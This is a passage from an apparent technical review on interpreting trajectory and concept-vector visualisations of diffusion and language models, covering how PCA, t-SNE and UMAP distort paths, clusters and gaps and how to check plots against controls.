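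As a further check, they averaged the middle-layer activations of runs with different seeds, at the first step only. With three seeds the score rose to 0.716, but with six it fell to 0.675, below the original. They suggest that too much averaging mixes conflicting solutions. This is plausible, but both changes are small.

### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP flatten points

A row of decoded images needs no dimensionality reduction, but it shows only one run. To compare hundreds of runs, designers reduce each state to a dot, usually with one of three methods.

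Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average point, finds the direction in which the points vary most, and then finds the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. Each point's positions along these two directions become its coordinates in the plot. Straight lines stay straight, and distances can shrink but never grow. Two states that differ only in the discarded directions land on the same spot. PCA also gives the share of the total variance that the two axes retain. If the share is 60%, the plot leaves out 40% of the variance.

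t-SNE gives up on preserving the overall layout and tries to keep neighbours together:

1. For each point $h_i$, turn the distances to all other points into probabilities of being its neighbour, $p_{j|i} \propto e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}$. The width $\sigma_i$ is smaller in crowded regions, and a setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count.
2. Combine the two directions into one number for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2N$, where $N$ is the number of points.
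3. Scatter dots $l_i$ on the page and compute a similar number for each pair of dots, $q_{ij} \propto 1/(1+\|l_i-l_j\|^2)$.
4. Move the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\ln(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

The mismatch increases more when true neighbours are placed far apart than when distant points are placed close together. If a pair with $p = 0.1$ ends up so far apart that $q = 0.01$, it adds $0.1 \ln 10 \approx 0.23$ to the total. A pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.1$ contributes about −0.02. This second error raises the total only indirectly, because the $q$ values sum to 1 and other pairs must then get less. t-SNE therefore mainly keeps true neighbours close, and only loosely constrains the distances between separate groups.

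UMAP has a similar aim but starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, giving full strength to the closest and less to the rest. If the link from A to B has strength 0.8 and the link from B to A has strength 0.5, UMAP merges them into one of strength $0.8 + 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. It then pulls linked dots together on the page and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. The setting n_neighbors determines how many links each point starts with, and min_dist determines how tightly the dots can pack.

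The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no units, and a new random seed can rearrange the whole plot. The algorithms don't use the order of the states. A run's points form a curve when successive states are similar enough to count as neighbours, and the designer then draws a line through the points in order. These curves can seriously mislead readers about distance and direction, as the next section explains.

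### One map for every run

Lee and colleagues fitted a single UMAP to the latent vectors in Diffusion Explainer from every timestep, prompt, guidance scale and random seed. In the stability test mentioned earlier, they tried n_neighbors from 5 to 30, min_dist from 0.1 to 0.99 and three seeds, then chose n_neighbors of 15, min_dist of 0.99 and seed 0. The high min_dist spreads the dots out, which makes a curve easier to follow but hides how densely the original vectors cluster.

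The rabbit with and without "pixar character" can be compared because both runs are plotted on the same map. If each prompt had its own UMAP, the two sets of coordinates would be unrelated, and a gap between the curves would mean nothing. However, sharing a map makes each dot's position depend on all the others. The tool offers 13 prompts, each paired with a variant, and computes everything in advance. Refitting the map with a fourteenth prompt could change the shapes of the existing curves, even though the runs themselves would be the same.

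Users can check the plot by setting the guidance scale to 0 (the tool offers 0, 1, 7 and 20). At 0, the guidance formula leaves only the prediction made without the prompt, so two prompts that share a seed should pass through exactly the same latents. Any visible gap between their curves must then come from UMAP. A gap of the same size at a scale of 7 wouldn't be evidence that the extra words changed anything.

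### Arranging the dots by step

A single map makes it hard to see at which step something happened. Prasad, van Gorp and colleagues (2024), in *EvolvED*, addressed this by giving each step its own place on the page. In the radial layout, the noisiest states sit at the centre and later steps form rings around it. In the rectilinear layout, the steps are vertical bands from left to right. The algorithm positions the dots by minimising a weighted sum of three costs:

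$$C = \alpha C_{\text{neighbours}} + \beta C_{\text{step}} + \gamma C_{\text{alignment}}.$$

The first is the t-SNE mismatch, computed separately within each step. The second pulls each dot towards the ring or band for its step. The third penalises sideways jumps by the same image between successive steps. In the radial layout, the penalty for a jump from angle $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is $1-|\cos((\theta'-\theta)/2)|$, which is 0 for no change, 0.29 for a quarter turn and 1 for a half turn.

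The layout therefore produces the outward movement of every path and some of its smoothness. The alignment cost has a low weight (0.2 in the radial layout, against 1 for each of the other two costs), but it always favours orderly paths. To check how the layout affected neighbours, Prasad and colleagues measured how many of a dot's seven nearest neighbours on the page were also close in the original data, and how many of its original neighbours stayed close on the page. Compared with an ordinary t-SNE for each step, the first measure was similar and the second was slightly worse, mainly in the noisy early steps. Adding the alignment cost changed little. These results are reassuring about groups within a ring, but both measures work within a single step, so they don't show whether a path that bends between rings reflects a real change.

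Prasad and colleagues pass the intermediate images through a separate feature extractor and plot its output, so the dots also don't represent the diffusion model's own vectors. They compared several extractors on the same 1,000 images from GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, with prompts such as "tiger", "shark" and "plane". With raw pixels, the plot failed to separate birds, balls and tigers even when the images were clearly different. With CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the noisy early images formed meaningless groups, such as random dogs and cars, and useful groups appeared only in the last 30–40% of the steps. With an image classifier trained to tolerate distorted inputs, blue sharks and red fruit separated within the first 10% of the steps, and dogs and tigers on green backgrounds soon grouped together.

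The images were identical, so the differences in timing came entirely from the extractors. A claim such as "the model settles the background before the animal" therefore needs at least the qualification "as seen through this classifier". The differences mostly disappeared when Prasad and colleagues used predicted clean images, which is a good reason to prefer those images. However, they judged extractors partly by whether the groups were mixed at first and distinct later, as they expected. If an extractor is chosen this way, a finding that groups emerge gradually is partly a result of that choice.

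One case study used 50 Stable Diffusion portraits for each of 48 prompts, which varied age, gender, hair colour, eye colour and whether the person wore a necklace. On a map of 11 rings, men and women separated by the third ring and young and old people by the fourth. Hair colours separated about halfway through for young people but stayed mixed for old people, because prompts for old people with brown or blonde hair often produced grey hair. This last finding is the most reliable, since anyone can confirm it by looking at the finished portraits.

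Prasad and colleagues' comparison of two samplers is harder to interpret. With DDPM, which removes noise gradually, groups formed steadily. With Euler Ancestral, the groups stayed mixed for the first 40% of the steps and then separated quickly. They suggest that this late separation may leave room for more diverse images. But each ring represents a step, and two samplers can have different amounts of noise left at the same step. Even a perfect network makes vaguer predictions when there is more noise, so a fair comparison would use rings with equal noise.

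### Plotting a chain of reasoning

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, plot language models answering multiple-choice questions. They split the model's written reasoning into separate thoughts, such as sentences, and after each thought they compute how likely the model would be to give each answer at that point. The distance from a state $s$ to an answer $c$ is the model's perplexity for it,

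$$d(s,c) = p(c \mid s)^{-1/|c|},$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This is one divided by the typical probability per token, so a certain answer has a distance of 1 and an unlikely one a large distance. If three answers have typical token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the distances are 2, 4 and 4. Dividing by the total gives the state's coordinates, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

Zhou and colleagues then put the correct answer first for every question so that many questions can share a map. They use t-SNE to project everything into two dimensions and draw density maps for each fifth of the reasoning, with separate maps for runs that ended in right and wrong answers. The wrong answers stay in arbitrary order, so a cluster around the third option mixes unrelated mistakes.

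They also add a landmark for each answer, but the landmarks' coordinates don't sum to 1, as every state's do. With three options, the landmark for the first is (0, 1/3, 1/3), which sums to 2/3. A model that is certain of the first answer has coordinates near (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is 0.24 away from the landmark, while a completely undecided model is 0.33 away. Certainty brings a state closer to the landmark, but by less than a reader would expect if the landmark represents the answer.

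On 50 problems from AQuA, a set of mathematics questions, the states of larger models concentrated around the correct answer sooner. The four models' accuracy ranged from 15.8% to 84.4%. Runs that ended in a wrong answer tended to settle on it early, in one case after 20–40% of the states, while successful runs usually reached the right answer in the last fifth. This difference could help spot likely errors. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model on the same coordinates, and it improved accuracy in most of their tests.

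A more serious problem is that one of the accompanying charts measures uncertainty as the entropy of the coordinates, $-\sum d \log d$, although the coordinates are distances, not probabilities. With distances of 1, 1,000 and 1,000, the first answer is certain, yet the entropy is 0.70 out of a possible 1.10. With distances of 2, 2 and 1,000, the first two answers are tied, yet the entropy is only 0.03. The chart would therefore show far less uncertainty in the second case than in the first. The finding that larger models have lower uncertainty needs to be checked with actual probabilities.

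The map does not show the content of the reasoning, so two chains of thought with completely different arguments get the same dot if they lead to the same answer probabilities. The model does not normally answer after every thought, so each dot describes what would have happened if it had stopped there. The method also requires access to answer probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

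### Models with only two dimensions

Another approach is to avoid flattening by using a model whose data are already two-dimensional. *Diffusion Explorer* (Helbling and Chau, 2025) presents a web page where visitors train a small diffusion model on points in a plane. A visitor draws a shape with the mouse, waits about ten seconds for training, and watches random dots move into the shape. Each dot follows exactly the path the model computed, and contour lines show how the whole distribution changes.

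If the visitor draws a smiley face, the face is the distribution and each dot is one sample. The face is therefore comparable to the full range of pictures that Stable Diffusion could make, and each dot to a single picture. It is easy to mistake the whole face for a single picture, especially because an animation of it emerging from noise looks very much like a portrait emerging from noise.

An accurate drawing also doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. In *InJecteD*, Jain, Naveed and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on two-dimensional shapes, including a bullseye and a dinosaur, and measured how closely each point's predicted movement aligned with the direction to its final position. For the bullseye, they report a near-perfect alignment of over 0.9 in the later steps. A few sentences later, they report an average alignment of about 0.2 early on, peaking at around 0.4 in the middle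 and falling to 0 at the end. These figures can't both describe the same quantity, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Helbling and Chau argue that two dimensions are enough to show many geometric properties of diffusion models faithfully. That is true of the basic rule by which samples move, since the mathematics is the same. But random noise is distributed differently. In two dimensions, 39% of standard Gaussian starting points lie within a distance of 1 from the centre. In Stable Diffusion's usual latent space, which has 16,384 dimensions, they almost always lie between 125 and 131 from the centre. A visitor to the web page will therefore see many dots start near the middle, which practically never happens in the full-sized model.

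## Does the shape of a trajectory plot say what the model did?

A trajectory plot usually shows a smooth curve with a bend or two, and the bends that viewers try to interpret often don't correspond to anything the model did. Random walks also produce smooth bends under PCA, and diffusion models that sample deterministically follow almost the same curve whatever image they are generating. The empty space between groups of dots on a t-SNE map is no easier to interpret.

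### Random steps make smooth curves

In a random walk, every step goes in a random direction that has nothing to do with the earlier ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk when the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the position along the $k$-th axis is

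$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

where $\lambda_k$ measures how much the walk varies along that axis. Along the first axis the walk follows half a cosine wave, from one extreme to the other, and along the second it follows a full wave. Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a smooth figure known as a Lissajous curve. For the first two axes the figure is a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, and it turns exactly halfway through the walk.

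This is surprising because we expect random movement to look jagged. The explanation is that two random directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01). If every step has length 1, then by Pythagoras the distance between two states is about 10 after 100 steps and about 30 after 900 steps. The distances between states are therefore practically the same in every such walk. Apart from mirror images, the shape that PCA draws depends only on these distances, so it comes out the same every time.

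The values $\lambda_k$ fall as $1/k^2$, so the share of the variance along axis $k$ is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

which gives about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three axes. A plot of the first two axes retains 76% of the variance of a path that has no structure at all, and 12 axes retain 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked this with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The gap between the measured waves and the predicted ones was generally narrower than the plotted lines.

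The formula is exact only for infinitely long walks, but it is very close for short ones. With 40 states joined by equal steps at right angles, the first two axes retain 76% of the variance. A language model with 40 layers produces about that many states per token, each with several thousand numbers. If every layer added a vector of the same size, unrelated to those added by earlier layers, the plot would show a smooth arc that turns near layer 20. A viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model finishes processing the prompt at layer 20 and then starts producing the answer.

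Plotting the second axis against the third can be even more misleading, because the curve crosses itself. Five-sixths of the way through, the walk seems to return to where it was after one-sixth. In a walk of 1,000 unit steps, those two states are about 26 units apart, compared with 32 between the start and the end.

The result holds for any distribution of steps, provided they average zero and vary across many more dimensions than there are steps. If the steps share a common direction, as they do when a model moves from noise to an image, the first PCA axis captures that drift and the other axes still trace waves. A pull towards a fixed centre can break the pattern. When each step also moved the state 0.01% of the way back to the centre, 1,000 steps looked almost exactly like a random walk without the pull, but at 10% the curves were unrecognisable. PCA can therefore distinguish some processes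 from a random walk, but only if someone compares the two.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared random walks with real training runs. One run trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They recorded the weights at 1,500 consecutive steps in the middle of training, and the PCA curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first axis had a larger share of the variance. The training still worked, and the finished network classified 71% of its validation images correctly. A curve that matches a random walk is therefore no evidence of structure, but it doesn't show that the process was random either.

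### One curve for every picture

Diffusion trajectories also share a common shape, but this comes from the models rather than from PCA. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies samplers that add no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the image. Its experiments use a model of small photographs (CIFAR-10), a model that draws a requested class of object (ImageNet), and Stable Diffusion v1.5, which follows text prompts.

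They simulated 5,000 runs of 100 steps each, varying the starting noise, the classes and the prompts, and measured how far each path strayed from the straight line between its start and end. For ImageNet, the greatest deviation was about 30, only 0.34% of the roughly 8,800 between start and end. The deviation grew as the noise level fell from 80 to about 10, then shrank quickly.

To see the shape of this small deviation, they used the start-to-end line as one axis and applied PCA to the rest. Two more axes captured about 85% of the remaining variance. Paths rebuilt from these three axes gave predicted clean images that were almost indistinguishable from those of the real paths, whereas paths rebuilt from the line alone gave visibly different images.

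In three dimensions, every path had the same "boomerang" shape, nearly straight for about 80% of its length, then bending and twisting near the end. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by calculating how sharply 30 paths from each model bent and twisted at each point, which gave very similar profiles. They warn that their plots greatly stretch the two sideways axes. Drawn to scale on a page 20 centimetres wide, the ImageNet curve would stray from a straight line by about 0.7 millimetres.

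The length of the path also depends little on the image being generated. Chen and colleagues show that it is approximately $\sigma_T\sqrt d$, where $\sigma_T$ is the starting noise level and $d$ is the number of values in an image. The ImageNet model has $\sigma_T = 80$ and $d = 64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$, which gives about 8,870, close to the measured value. A long path on a plot therefore doesn't mean that the image was harder to generate.

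They explain the bend with an idealised model whose predictions depend only on its training images. When the noise is strong, the best prediction is roughly the average of the training set, so every run moves in a straight line towards nearly the same point. Near the end, one image dominates the prediction and the path is straight again. The path bends in between, as the prediction changes from the average to a particular image.

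Straightness also depends on how the states are scaled. Chen and colleagues use coordinates in which a noisy state is the image plus $\sigma$ times the noise. In the formula given earlier for diffusion models, the squares of the two weights add up to 1, which turns the same straight line into an arc. If the image and the noise have equal length and are at right angles, the arc strays from its chord by up to 21% of the chord's length. The run and the finished image are the same under either scaling, so a viewer who sees a gentle arc in one tool and a straight line in another can't tell from that whether the two models behave differently.

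### Where the content can still be

Chen and colleagues rotated and reflected the curves to line them up before drawing them, and each curve was already on axes computed from its own run. In a space of pixel values, a rotation can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a car. Two paths with the same shape can therefore lie in different places, point in different directions and end at completely different images, so their result doesn't show that the paths contain no information about the picture.

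A deviation of 30 is tiny compared with the 8,800 that separates the noise from the image, but it is large relative to the image itself. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do, an image of this size can have a length of at most 111, and 30 is more than a quarter of that. This is probably why a straight line was not enough to reproduce the predicted images.

*LEAP* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why the paths line up. It assumes that the data form round clusters of equal spread. Under that assumption, the part of the noise outside the space spanned by the cluster centres is only scaled, by the same factor in every run, and all content-specific changes happen inside that space. The paper proves that, after a suitable rotation, the difference between any two paths becomes negligible compared with the length of the noise as the number of dimensions grows.

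But the difference can still be as large as the content itself. Zheng and colleagues' error bound contains a term for the size of the cluster centres, which disappears only when they divide by the much larger length of the noise. Their theorem also requires the cluster centres to span relatively few dimensions. They call their assumption mild because a mixture of clusters can approximate any distribution, but approximating real photographs well might take so many clusters that the centres span too many dimensions. They also plotted 100 runs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different prompts, which formed a narrow tube, so the pattern isn't limited to older models.

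The bend itself does contain some information. If $r$ is the predicted clean image and $x$ the state at noise level $\sigma$, Chen and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dr}{d\sigma} = -\sigma\,\frac{d^2x}{d\sigma^2}.$$

In these coordinates, a path bends wherever the prediction changes and is straight elsewhere. But because of the factor $\sigma$, the same rate of change in the prediction bends the path 40 times less at a noise level of 40 than at 1. The predicted image may therefore change substantially, for example in its layout, along the long section that looks straight.

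This also affects plots that compare two prompts with the same starting noise, which are probably the most useful trajectory plots. Suppose the two predictions differ by a fixed amount $\delta$ from the first step. The gap between the paths then grows as $\delta(1-\sigma/80)$, because the sampler moves towards its prediction only gradually. If $\delta$ has length 60, the paths are 30 apart at noise level 40, where each state has length about 4,400. The gap is less than 1% of that, too small to see on a plot that fits the whole path. A viewer would conclude that changing the prompt made no difference until late in the run, although it had affected every prediction.

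If the plot uses PCA and both runs share the same axes, the states differ by at least the visible gap between their paths. The prompts must therefore have had an effect by the step where the paths visibly separate, though it may have begun earlier. Plotting the distance between the two predicted clean images at each step is a better way to find out when the effect began.

### The space between groups

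Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that one can add the same constant to the squared distance between every pair of points without changing t-SNE's solutions. With $D_{ij}$ for the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $C$ for the constant, t-SNE's neighbour probabilities become

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

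The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term and cancels. The perplexity setting then selects the same widths $\sigma_i$ as before. The rest of the algorithm uses only these probabilities, so it cannot recover $C$.

Suppose there are two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups. The silhouette, one measure of how well groups separate, is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ for each point, where $a$ is the point's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. Here $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so the silhouette is 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.44, and the silhouette falls to about 0.04. Points in different groups are now only 4% farther apart than points in the same group, instead of three times as far. t-SNE still has the same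 solutions, so its plot can show the same two clusters with the same gap between them.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset, one can construct another that has the same set of t-SNE solutions at every perplexity but whose silhouette score, a measure of cluster separation, is the original's multiplied by any chosen factor between 0 and 1. They built such a dataset for real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original. Many people first reduce their data with PCA, which makes the match inexact, but in the experiments, data with very different degrees of separation still produced similar plots.

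Diffusion models produce something very similar to this added constant. If many runs are compared at the same step, each with its own noise of weight $b$ in $d$ dimensions, the noise adds about $2b^2d$ to the squared distance between any two runs. In Stable Diffusion's usual latent space, with 16,384 dimensions, this is about $32{,}800\,b^2$, and it varies from pair to pair by only about 1%. A t-SNE map of these noisy latents could therefore show cats and dogs as separate islands at a step where the difference between them contributes only a few per cent of the squared distance. The groups would be real, and finding them under so much noise could be useful, a possible benefit that Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work. But the gap between the islands would greatly exaggerate how far the model had separated cats from dogs.

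t-SNE has the opposite problem with isolated points. Bergam and colleagues measure how isolated a point is by comparing its gap from the other points with the greatest distance among those others. They prove that for large datasets, no stationary t-SNE plot can show a ratio much above 3.3, however extreme the original point was, and in practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. If a model's state jumped far away for one step and then returned, a t-SNE trajectory might place that dot among its neighbours and hide the jump.

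Small changes to the data can also alter a t-SNE map completely. With 200 points that were all almost equally far apart, changing the squared distances by 1% or less produced very different plots. In another experiment, 400 points in 2,000 dimensions formed two clear groups until Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the overall average. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the map. A designer could easily cause this by accident by adding an "average image" as a landmark before computing the layout.

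*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) lists reading distance from such gaps as a common error. Its survey of 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business found that misinterpretation of projections was common in general.

### Unstable maps, and stable ones that are wrong

UMAP behaves similarly to t-SNE. When Bergam and colleagues applied it to their impostor cell data, the picture was qualitatively the same, but the groups changed places. UMAP was also very unstable for points that were almost equally far apart. Adding a single point disrupted the plot less than with t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the groups considerably.

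In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) tested how much UMAP's maps depend on the random seed. They ran UMAP with the default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, aligned each map with the first one, and measured the remaining difference. Some datasets gave nearly the same map every time, while others gave very different maps. For a set of points forming circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters varied between runs, so two people using the same data and settings could disagree about how many groups there were.

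A stable plot can still be misleading, however. Nylund and colleagues also ran UMAP repeatedly on points drawn from a three-dimensional bell curve, which has no groups. Every run produced dense and sparse patches in almost the same places. The patches came from chance variation in the sample, and rerunning UMAP could not reveal this because every run used the same sample. For a diffusion model, changing UMAP's seed is therefore a much weaker test than generating a new set of images.

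### What is safe to read from each kind of map

PCA never stretches distances, so if both axes have the same scale, dots that are far apart represent states that are far apart, but dots that touch may also represent distant states. A turn in the path or a high share of retained variance means little without a comparison to a random walk of the same length. When several runs are plotted on the same axes, their directions and endpoints are usually more informative than their curvature.

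PCA always gives the same plot for the same data, but the plot can be sensitive to which data one includes. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) applied PCA to 6,188 worm cells that form several branching paths as they develop. After they added duplicates of unusual cells equal to 1% of the data, only one path remained clear. Anyone designing a trajectory plot should therefore check whether a few unusual runs determine the axes for all the others.

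The best-supported reading of a t-SNE map is that dots in the same tight group are probably neighbours in the original space. The theorem doesn't undermine this reading, because adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change which points are nearest to which, but the algorithm still gets some individual neighbours wrong. The width of a gap, the direction of a path and a state's apparent distance from the rest are unreliable. UMAP supports roughly the same reading, but only for groups that also appear in other runs and with slightly different data. With both methods, a smooth curve means little, since almost any process that moves in small steps produces one.

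### Checking a plot before interpreting it

The obvious control for a PCA plot is a random walk with the same number of states and dimensions and the same step lengths as the model's path. If the two curves look alike, the bends need no further explanation. This control is too weak for a diffusion model, because a deterministic run will have the boomerang shape whatever its prompt. A better control is a set of runs with unrelated prompts. If a path bends because the model is adding a hat, the bend should be different when the prompt doesn't mention one.

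When maps change from run to run, Nylund and colleagues suggest making many, lining them up and plotting each point at its median position. To weaken stable but accidental patterns, they add a little noise to the data or leave out some points before making each map. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened the false patterns without much effect on the usual quality scores. With more noise, or when they left points out, the maps became worse at showing neighbours but often better at showing the overall layout.

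In a median map, a trajectory could follow a route that none of the individual maps contains. Nylund and colleagues claim that the median guarantees a position that occurred in at least one map, but this is wrong if one takes the median of each coordinate separately. If a dot is at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (5, 1) in three maps, its median position is (1, 1), which it does not occupy in any of them. Drawing several complete maps side by side avoids this problem and lets viewers see whether a particular bend appears in all of them.

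Distortion scores compare a map with the original data. Trustworthiness is high when neighbours on the page were also neighbours in the original space, and continuity is high when the original neighbours stay together on the page. Stress measures how far the distances on the page depart from the original ones. Hasan and colleagues found that a method can score well on unaltered data, as t-SNE did, and still change substantially when the data changes a little. When they added a small amount of noise to 2,000 points on a rolled-up sheet, part of the continuous strip broke apart in the UMAP map. They therefore recommend recalculating the scores under several kinds of small change and checking which points are responsible when a score varies.

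Scores based on neighbours can't detect the problem in the worked t-SNE example. Adding 100 to every squared distance leaves the order of neighbours unchanged, so a given map gets the same trustworthiness and continuity for both versions of the data, even though one has hardly any separation. Stress would reveal the difference because it depends on the distances. Anyone who wants to interpret a gap should report stress or, better still, the original distance that the gap is supposed to represent.

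*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine a trajectory plot with this kind of evidence. The researchers followed small transformers through training, not generation, but the method carries over. The models learned to predict numbers from examples, and there were two known ways to do this, either with a general method called ridge regression or by memorising the tasks in the training data. The researchers recorded each model's predictions for 512 sequences at many points in training and applied PCA to the predictions of all the models together. They then added the predictions of the two known methods to the plot, without using them to compute the axes.

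For a middle range of task variety, the paths first curved towards ridge regression and later moved to the memorised solution. The two axes captured only 27.5% of the variance, much less than the 76% for a single random walk. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many models shared the axes, but low retained variance doesn't make a plot useless. This plot is convincing because the same pattern appeared without the projection. In the full space of predictions, the models approached ridge regression and then moved away, and their error on unfamiliar tasks fell and then rose.

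A similar plot for an image generator could include reference points for "only a dog", "only a cat" and "both", each computed in the same way as the states of the run. The designer could also report the distance from every state to each reference point, measured before projection. If the curve approached "cat" halfway through but the measured distance to "cat" didn't shrink, the projection would have produced the apparent approach.

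### Changing the prompt midway

None of these checks can show when a model's choice becomes fixed, because that requires changing something during the run. One way is to start with the prompt "a cat on a sofa", switch to "a dog on a sofa" at some step, and see which animal is in the finished picture. Repeating this with many starting noises gives the share of runs that follow the new prompt for each possible switching step. If the share is 95% for a switch at step 5 and 10% for a switch at step 20, the animal usually becomes fixed between those steps.

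The earlier example of a single pixel shows why there may be no sharp moment of decision. There, a noisy value $x$ multiplied the odds of +1 by $e^{2x/s^2}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the old prompt made +1 nine times as likely as −1, and the new prompt makes it nine times less likely. After the switch, the odds of +1 are

$$\frac{e^{2x/s^2}}{9}.$$

At $x = 0.5$, the pixel has a 23% chance of ending at +1 if the noise variance is 1, and an 86% chance if it is 0.25. The prompt is equally strong in both cases, but as the noise falls, the same state becomes stronger evidence for +1 and eventually outweighs the prompt.

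The experiment should treat each feature separately, since the position of the sofa may be fixed long before the colour of the fur. It also needs a control where the second prompt paraphrases the first, to measure how much a switch changes the picture even when the meaning stays the same. It should report the guidance scale, because a high value exaggerates the effect of the new prompt and might let it change the picture later in the run than it otherwise would. A half-formed cat combined with a prompt for a dog may rarely occur in ordinary use, so a strange hybrid would be weak evidence about a normal run.

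Switching prompts can't reveal when the model settles a feature that neither prompt affects, such as the pose of the rabbit in Diffusion Explainer. One can find this out by finishing the picture many times from the same intermediate state, as suggested earlier for the video model, and seeing how often the pose changes.

Chen and colleagues think that several possible images influence a run until the noise level falls to about 10, where the path is farthest from its straight line, and that one image then takes over. This can be tested by changing the prompt during a run. If they are right, a new prompt should usually succeed before that point and fail after it. If the layout is already fixed at a noise level of 40, where the path still looks straight, the bend is a poor guide to when the model settles the picture.

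## How is a concept vector found and shown to users?

A concept vector is a direction in a model's activations or latent space that someone has matched with a human idea, such as "smiling" or "formal". Two methods can produce quite different vectors for the same idea in the same model, but a slider labelled "smile" looks the same whichever method its designer used.

### Concept activation vectors

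Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV, for image classifiers. Their recipe for "striped" goes as follows:

1. Collect some pictures of striped things (30 from a search engine can be enough) and a set of random pictures.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations $f(x)$ at one layer.
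3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It computes $w \cdot f(x) + b$ and labels a picture "striped" if the result is positive.
4. Scale the weights $w$ to length 1. This is the CAV, $v$. It is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and points to the striped side.

So far, the CAV shows only that the layer's activations differ between striped pictures and others. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues calculate how fast the zebra score $h$ rises as the activation moves along $v$:

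$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

If the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and a step of 0.1 along $v$ raises the score by about 0.04. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photos with positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photos with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra photos}}.$$

The TCAV score is easy to read but ignores the size of the effect. If 90 photos have a sensitivity of 0.01 and the other 10 have −5, the score is 0.9, although the average sensitivity is about −0.5.

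Any two sets of pictures will give a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject the concept unless the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. But the striped pictures are the same in every run, so if most of them show shirts, all 500 vectors will lean towards shirts and the test won't detect it.

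A simple way to look for such problems is to sort other pictures by how closely their activations align with the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. They also describe a relative CAV, which replaces the random pictures with pictures of a competing concept, such as brown hair when the concept is black hair.

### What to measure in a generator

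A generator has no zebra score, so someone has to choose a different $h$, and the choice determines what the sensitivity explains.

For a language model, the natural choice is the log-probability of one token, such as "she" after "The nurse said that". This isn't quite the same as using the token's raw score, which would match Kim and colleagues' method more closely. If a step along $v$ raises the raw score of token $j$ at rate $s_j$, the log-probability of token $i$ changes at rate

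$$s_i - \sum_j p_j s_j.$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their raw scores rise at rates 1, 2 and 0. The first token's log-probability changes at rate $1 - (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) = -0.2$. The token becomes less likely even though its raw score rises, because the second token's raw score rises faster. The first token's sensitivity is therefore positive when measured with the raw score but negative when measured with the log-probability.

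One can explain a whole answer at once, rather than token by token, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This score depends on the exact wording, so a vector that makes the model express the same point in different words would lower it.

For images, $h$ can be an outside classifier's score on the finished picture. Jeong, Liu and Berger (*Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, 2022) use this approach for StyleGAN, a family of GANs known for realistic faces. They move a latent vector along a direction in equal steps, generate a face at each step, and score every face with classifiers for attributes such as age and smiling. They then fit a straight line to each attribute's scores and display the line's slope and how well it fits. In one example, moving along a "youth" direction changed little except age in one face, but also changed the smile in a second and removed the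 glasses from a third.

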